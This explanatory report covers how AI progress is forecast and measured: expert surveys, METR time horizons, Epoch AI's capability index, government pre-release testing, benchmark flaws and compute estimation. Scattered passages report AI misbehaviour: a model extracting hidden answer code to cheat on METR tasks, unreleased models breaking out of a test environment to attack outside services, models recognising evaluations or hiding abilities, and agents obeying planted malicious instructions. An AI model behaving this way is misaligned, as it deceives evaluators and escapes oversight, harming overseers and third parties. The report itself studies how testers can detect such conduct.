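The economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the AI professionals expected 5.3%. The economists also thought that rapid progress would cut the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

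Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about when such AI would arrive. This suggests that a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would help an official planning unemployment insurance less than research on what happens to workers once their employers have it.

The sample is the main weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey, and later excluded some of those responses. The economists who remained were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and continent, which had little effect on the main results, but people willing to spend a working day forecasting AI may be unusual in other ways.

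### The trouble with questions

LEAP's first wave had its own question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the first version of the paper reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a share of panellists is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it does not. The average share they should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is also the answer that LEAP's scoring rule for such questions rewards. With the same beliefs, they would answer 10% if they gave the most likely share, or 20% if they misread the question as asking for a probability.

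The researchers accepted the criticism and changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas the panel's vote will give a definite result to score. They also noted that their main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. Both points are fair, but the correction could not fix the answers, since nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. Asking for each person's own probability as well would have been safer, even without a way to score it.

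Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress and there was no option for less. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply shows how differently people can read the same description, and the "slow" label may have made lower expectations seem unreasonable.

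Wording can have much larger effects than the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In another survey, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison.

The best response is to keep the wording fixed and track how the answers change. If a description biases everyone's answers by the same amount each year, a shift in the median is still informative, even though the median itself is biased. LEAP plans to ask its recurring questions every year and to test alternative wordings. Until those results are in, officials have more reason to trust the direction in which a long-range forecast is moving than the year it gives.

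Long-range questions also give forecasters little reason to try hard. LEAP pays for accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast for 2050 during a three-year project. Karger and colleagues gave prizes for the quality of people's reasoning instead of paying for accuracy. Researchers have proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting what other well-informed people will say. This can encourage effort, but if the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards forecasters for repeating it. LEAP had not used this method in its first three waves.

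### What supporters would buy next

The most useful thing to fund would be more questions that resolve within six to 24 months, because their results quickly show whether expectations need to change. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was poor, but its users learned early that the panel expected progress on this kind of task to be too slow, which they could not have learned so soon from a forecast for 2040.

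These questions would be more useful if organisations used the same wording. One group may ask about AGI, another about "transformative AI" and a third about the automation of research, so an official cannot tell whether the forecasters disagree or are answering different questions. A government could make common definitions a condition of funding, while allowing new questions as events require.

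Supporters also want more forecasts that bear directly on policy. Most of LEAP's recent conditional questions have used the speed of AI progress as the condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave, the median expert forecast that reported US cybercrime losses would reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave, gives forecasts of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. These forecasts help show what is at stake, but officials cannot choose the speed of AI progress.

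Karger and colleagues came closer to a real policy choice by asking how six policies, including retraining and a universal basic income, would affect growth and labour force participation. To isolate a policy's effect, forecasters have to consider anything that might cause both the policy and the outcome. Alexander suggests working through combinations of the relevant conditions, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. A panel can manage a handful of conditions, and might start with those identified as most informative in interviews like the ones used to build the conditional trees.

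The last item on the list is to find out who is good at forecasting AI in particular. LEAP's organisers intend to identify their most accurate participants and see what they predict for later dates. This will take longer than it sounds. If one forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time, and another always says 50%, the first has the better expected Brier score (0.21 against 0.25) but would be ahead after 20 independent questions only about 77% of the time.

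The answers to forecasting questions about AI are also correlated. In a year of fast progress, everyone who expected it will score well on many questions, including people who would have expected it whatever the evidence. Questions about which of two capabilities will arrive first could test skill better, since a general speed-up would not favour either answer.

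## The case for independent tests of AI capability

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a series of measurements, so errors in the measurements become errors in the forecasts. Suppose AI systems can now do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours in a year, but if it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 130. Researchers have published both rates. Some people therefore think governments should find out which rate is right before they pay for forecasts.

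Security decisions also depend heavily on what systems can already do. IFP cites research in which existing models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. An official deciding whether to hold back such a model needs test results more than a forecast. Companies run these tests, but they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek V4 Pro's developer claimed that the model was only two months behind the best American models, while an outside tester estimated eight months.

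### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Times of two and eight hours give four hours.) For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates.
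3. The AI system tries each task several times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers then look for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It can be written p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is h, the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

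If h is eight hours and b is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is two hours. The eight-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system works alone, since AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

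In 2025, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

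These figures can have very wide error ranges. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about thirteen months of progress. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

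The noise comes from a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until recently take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the result on one task changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. The figure of "a working week" therefore depends partly on a judgement about how long somebody would have taken.

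METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The long-run doubling time also barely changed when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, going from 195.8 days to 196.5 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate too.

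A steady doubling time still might not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Officials who extrapolate the trend should know that some past doublings required little improvement in capability.

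Cheating has made at least one result unusable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports the three figures METR calculated: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for an employer, but a security official may care more that the model could break into the test.

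### Many benchmarks on one scale

Another problem is that no ordinary benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so an old model and a new one may never have been scored on the same useful benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares them through other models that share benchmarks with both.

The method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))). This is an S-curve that stays near zero while the benchmark is far too hard, rises through the middle, and flattens near 100%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores.

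Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the older one, an old model scores 73% and a middle one 95%, which puts the middle model 20 points ahead in capability. On the newer benchmark, the middle model scores 27% and a new one 73%, which puts the new model another 20 points ahead. The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, although the two took no benchmark in common.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). GPT-6 Astra later scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). It costs little to produce because it mostly reuses existing scores.

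A single number for AI capability makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically). Even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68. That is high enough for following general progress, but an official concerned about a particular danger needs the separate scores. Lee found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering.

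The index also inherits any flaws in its component benchmarks. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks use scores reported by developers. Another is METR's time horizon, so agreement between the index and METR is weaker confirmation than it looks. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

### Government testing

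METR and Epoch AI do much of their work on models that are already public, while government testers try to start before release. In a typical pre-release test, the company gives the testers access to the model, and perhaps to a version without its safeguards. The testers ask the model expert questions on dangerous subjects, have it attack simulated networks, and try to get past its safeguards. They compare the results with those of earlier models and human experts, then tell the company, which can still fix some of the problems. CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in this way and published the results in December 2024.

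AISI has also used its tests to follow trends, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. The models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from about a tenth to about half, and the length of cyber task they could complete unaided doubled roughly every eight months. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The jailbreak results are useful to security officials because the danger from a public model depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, and time horizons and capability indexes don't measure safeguards.

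CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 it found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material as agents using leading American models. IFP wants to expand CAISI's budget and let it advise senior officials directly.

A test can prove that a model can do something, but a failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better setup. Tests may also be too easy to show a model's limits. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. For its successor, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. When outside testers depend on the company to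 interpret a model's abilities, their results are only partly independent.

Testing is also slow. METR's time-horizon evaluations involve about 1,000 attempts, which should take a day but usually take at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review suspicious results. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published its summary on November 9. Officials with direct access can learn sooner, but even a prompt test before release comes after the company's staff have started using the model.

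### How benchmarks fail, and the proposed remedies

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many academic subjects, was meant to stay difficult as AI improved. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The newer model used tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but in less than two years the test has lost most of its room to measure further improvement. Other hard tests have little or no room left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench.

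Writing harder questions helps for a while, but it gets more expensive as fewer people can write and check them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. It is also easy to make mistakes when writing hard questions. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest. A model that answered every question in the easier tiers correctly would have scored only about 57%, and anyone watching its scores level off might have concluded that AI had reached a limit. Epoch AI now rescales the old results, so a raw score of 45.6% on those tiers becomes 80%.

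Leaked answers, by contrast, make models look better than they are. Companies train models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their solutions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly changed. Leaks may therefore distort comparisons between companies more than they distort the overall trend.

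Sarma and colleagues recommend three remedies for leaks: adding new questions every month, keeping test sets private, and having a program generate the questions at the time of the test. Scores could change because new questions are easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester has to keep some old questions or rerun old models. Private questions can still leak when they are sent to the model, so METR will use only providers that agree to keep no data from its private tasks. Keeping questions private also means fewer people can spot mistakes in them. Generated questions can't leak in advance, but they suit subjects where a program can both write a problem and check the answer, and companies can most easily train their models in those same subjects.

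A company can also tune a model to a test without seeing any answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, luck alone will make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. The organisation that runs the test can remedy this cheaply by limiting the number of private attempts and publishing every result.

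Comparisons with people have their own flaws. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's testers are also new to each project, so they are probably slower than someone who does the work every day, which would make the horizons too long. A task that METR calls two hours long may take a regular employee much less. On other benchmarks, the comparison depends heavily on which abilities the questions require. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both.

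More human testing would improve estimates of how long tasks take people, but it is expensive for long tasks. Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 100 forty-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million, before counting the tasks that nobody finishes. That is a small sum compared with what governments spend on AI but a large one for a nonprofit, and the task suite may need replacing within a year or two.

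It can also be unclear what a score measures. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got those two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, depending on the software that connected the model to the test. A tester with an ordinary setup might report that a model lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They built the exam from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the error rate on everyday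 questions may be lower, but the gap between single and repeated tries is still informative.

Whether a model's ceiling (the best it can do) or its floor (what it can do reliably) matters more depends on the decision. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Security officials should therefore look at the ceiling. An employer usually needs to know the floor, because if each step of a 20-step job has an independent 97% chance of going right, the model will complete the whole job correctly only 54% of the time.

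Most of these benchmarks also use tasks with answers that a program can check. METR's November update added a few tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

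Longer and more realistic tasks are the usual remedy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap probably arises because Naam used estimates instead of METR's direct measurements and because employees' tasks depend on knowledge of the company. Even so, officials shouldn't assume that a model with a week-long time horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

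Realistic tasks need human graders, who cost more than a program and grade less consistently. These tasks can also be dangerous because they give the model real tools. IFP describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, and notes that AISI and Anthropic have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

Another approach is to measure what people achieve with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from better researchers choosing the better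 model. This kind of study is closer to what an official wants to know, such as how much AI would help a novice make a weapon or an AI company speed up its research. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. People also differ so much in skill that precise answers require many participants, and new models may come out before a study is finished.

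None of these remedies deals fully with models that recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being checked can make a safety test worthless, and one that deliberately underperforms can hide a dangerous ability. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may be better at this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

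Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use, but this gets harder as models improve. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this works only if the model writes down what it has noticed. To measure capability, testers can train a model on examples of the task to bring out abilities it may be hiding, which requires deeper access from the company.

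### Who pays for the tests

FrontierMath shows how easily a respected test can lose its appearance of independence. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

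In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced its result for a different version, which used more computing power and was tested on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders had no good way to tell an honest difference from an unfair advantage. Epoch AI had arranged to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. Publishing results on those problems alongside the announcement would have removed much of the suspicion, and disclosing the funding at the start would have had no downside.

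Epoch AI has since been more open about such ties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the technical paper behind its Capabilities Index, states that Google DeepMind funded the work. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so anyone who doubts a ranking can recalculate it.

METR's agreements with companies vary more. Its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. For Mythos 5.2, METR worked unpaid and signed off on the final text, but Anthropic could edit the draft. METR got better terms for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study of AI's role in Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on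 trust.

Sarma and colleagues want lasting public and philanthropic funding for testers outside the AI companies. With that funding, testers would not need a company's money, but they would still need its cooperation, since nobody can test an unreleased model without access to it. A government that pays for independent tests should therefore also settle the terms of access, including early access to models without safeguards and the right to publish unfavourable results.

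## The case for data on computing power, investment and use

Supporters of routine statistics want governments to track what goes into AI, such as chips, electricity and money, and who uses the results. Developers can choose which benchmark scores to publish, and testing an unreleased model requires their cooperation, but they can't easily hide a data centre that draws as much power as a small city. The chip supplier, the utility and the local permit office all have records of it, and anyone who buys a satellite image can count its cooling fans.

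Inputs also change before capabilities do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so land cleared today shows roughly where a company could be training models in two years.

Investment can also be easier to predict than capability. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the biggest cloud companies would make $155.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter, and they made $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It helped that the quarter was already half over, but the projection was still far more accurate than LEAP's forecast for a programming benchmark, which proved years too slow. Sarma and colleagues also see "genuine predictive signal" in compute and investment trends.

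Data on AI use help a different kind of official, such as someone planning unemployment insurance, who needs to know what employers are doing with AI. Chip counts and capability tests cannot show this.

### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They pointed out that governments use regular statistics, such as inflation, to manage the economy, but learn about AI by calling in experts when a problem comes up. They wanted governments to monitor AI continuously, including research output, the performance of systems on the market, adoption in each sector, cases of harm, and who controls the talent, data and computing power.

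They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a specific official with a clear need. They most feared that a measurement body would have no connection to the people making decisions.

Most of these measurements now exist, but many are produced outside government. CAISI and AISI test models, and the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI. But the most detailed public estimates of who has AI chips come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit, and the most detailed data on what people do with AI come from the companies that sell it. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments left a gap, privately funded measurements that suited commercial interests would fill it. This has partly happened. Google DeepMind funded the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the code is public. A nonprofit's project can also end when its funding does, which is a more practical worry. Whittlestone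 and Clark wanted governments to own the core datasets.

The proposal would also limit governments to studying what an ordinary customer could see, without demanding access to company secrets. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but officials would have to estimate numbers that the companies know exactly.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the two main ways outsiders can work out a model's training compute when its developer does not disclose it.

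One is to count the operations that the training required. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. That makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, for a total of six:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

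A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose 2,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is 2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the first answer. The 40% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, which would put the total between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

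The methods agree this well only when the inputs are known. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 10 billion of its 100 billion, the true figure would be 6 × 10²³, a tenth of the estimate. The number format matters too, because the same chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Some sources also count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total.

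Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for its estimates of training compute. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for confident estimates, 10 for estimates that rest on ambiguous details, and 31 for speculative ones. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 about two years. Errors of this size are tolerable when measuring a trend over a decade but a serious problem when enforcing a legal threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and even a confident estimate of 6 × 10²⁴ has a range from 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

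When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI can infer its compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. Anyone using the database to study whether more compute leads to better scores has to leave these estimates out, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

### What training compute misses

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. An official who ranked the two models' capabilities by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

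Part of the explanation is the growing importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Outsiders rarely know how many there were, and an attempt that the developer discards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, rather than six. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that they achieve 5% to 20% of their peak speed, though its appendix gives 1% to 10%. If the 5% to 20% range is right, someone who assumed 40% would overestimate the compute by a factor of two to eight.

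A model's results may also improve without more training compute if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and chooses the best.

Final training runs are also a small part of what companies spend on developing models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released. These shares are rough, in part because about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Because experiments use chips less efficiently, final runs probably make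 up a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending.

This spending pattern matters for export controls. A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work could skip many of the experiments and build a similar model for much less. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence so far is inconclusive.

A government that tracked only chip sales could also have wrongly concluded that AI progress was slowing in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Meanwhile, the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to 3.6 months.

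### Chips, data centres and electricity

Chip and data-centre figures are still the best public guide to how much AI the world could train and run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres through news reports, permits or satellite images, and recognise them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power the chips can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

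The researchers then convert the power estimate into a number of chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the standard unit, draws 700 watts. Including the rest of the server and other computing equipment brings this to about 1,450 watts. A data centre with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 49,000 to 96,000.

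The researchers made a larger mistake with a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. They confused two types of cooling equipment and first estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for its size. The model can't estimate the power of Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are unreliable on their own. Combining all three is the sensible approach. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

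Coverage is the bigger gap. Epoch AI reported that its database covered 13 American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Many small data centres may never appear in the news.

Sales data can fill some of this gap, but not for chips that a company makes for itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates Amazon's stock of its own Trainium chips from satellite images, company statements and analysts' figures, one of which combines two types of chip. Chip counts can also understate growth in computing power. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

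Electricity use understates growth for a similar reason. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, and that capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period. Officials need electricity figures to plan the grid and computing figures to follow AI development.

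Who uses the chips, and for what, is the hardest thing for outsiders to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owns many, but outsiders can only guess how it divides them between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.3 million to 2.2 million for OpenAI. These ranges overlap too much to show which company had more. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably goes to organisations other than the leading developers, so the world total is a poor guide to what those developers can train.

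Z.ai and MiniMax revealed their research spending only because they were selling shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu call companies' financial filings their best source. Governments could get much of the same information by asking companies for it.

### Who uses AI, and for what

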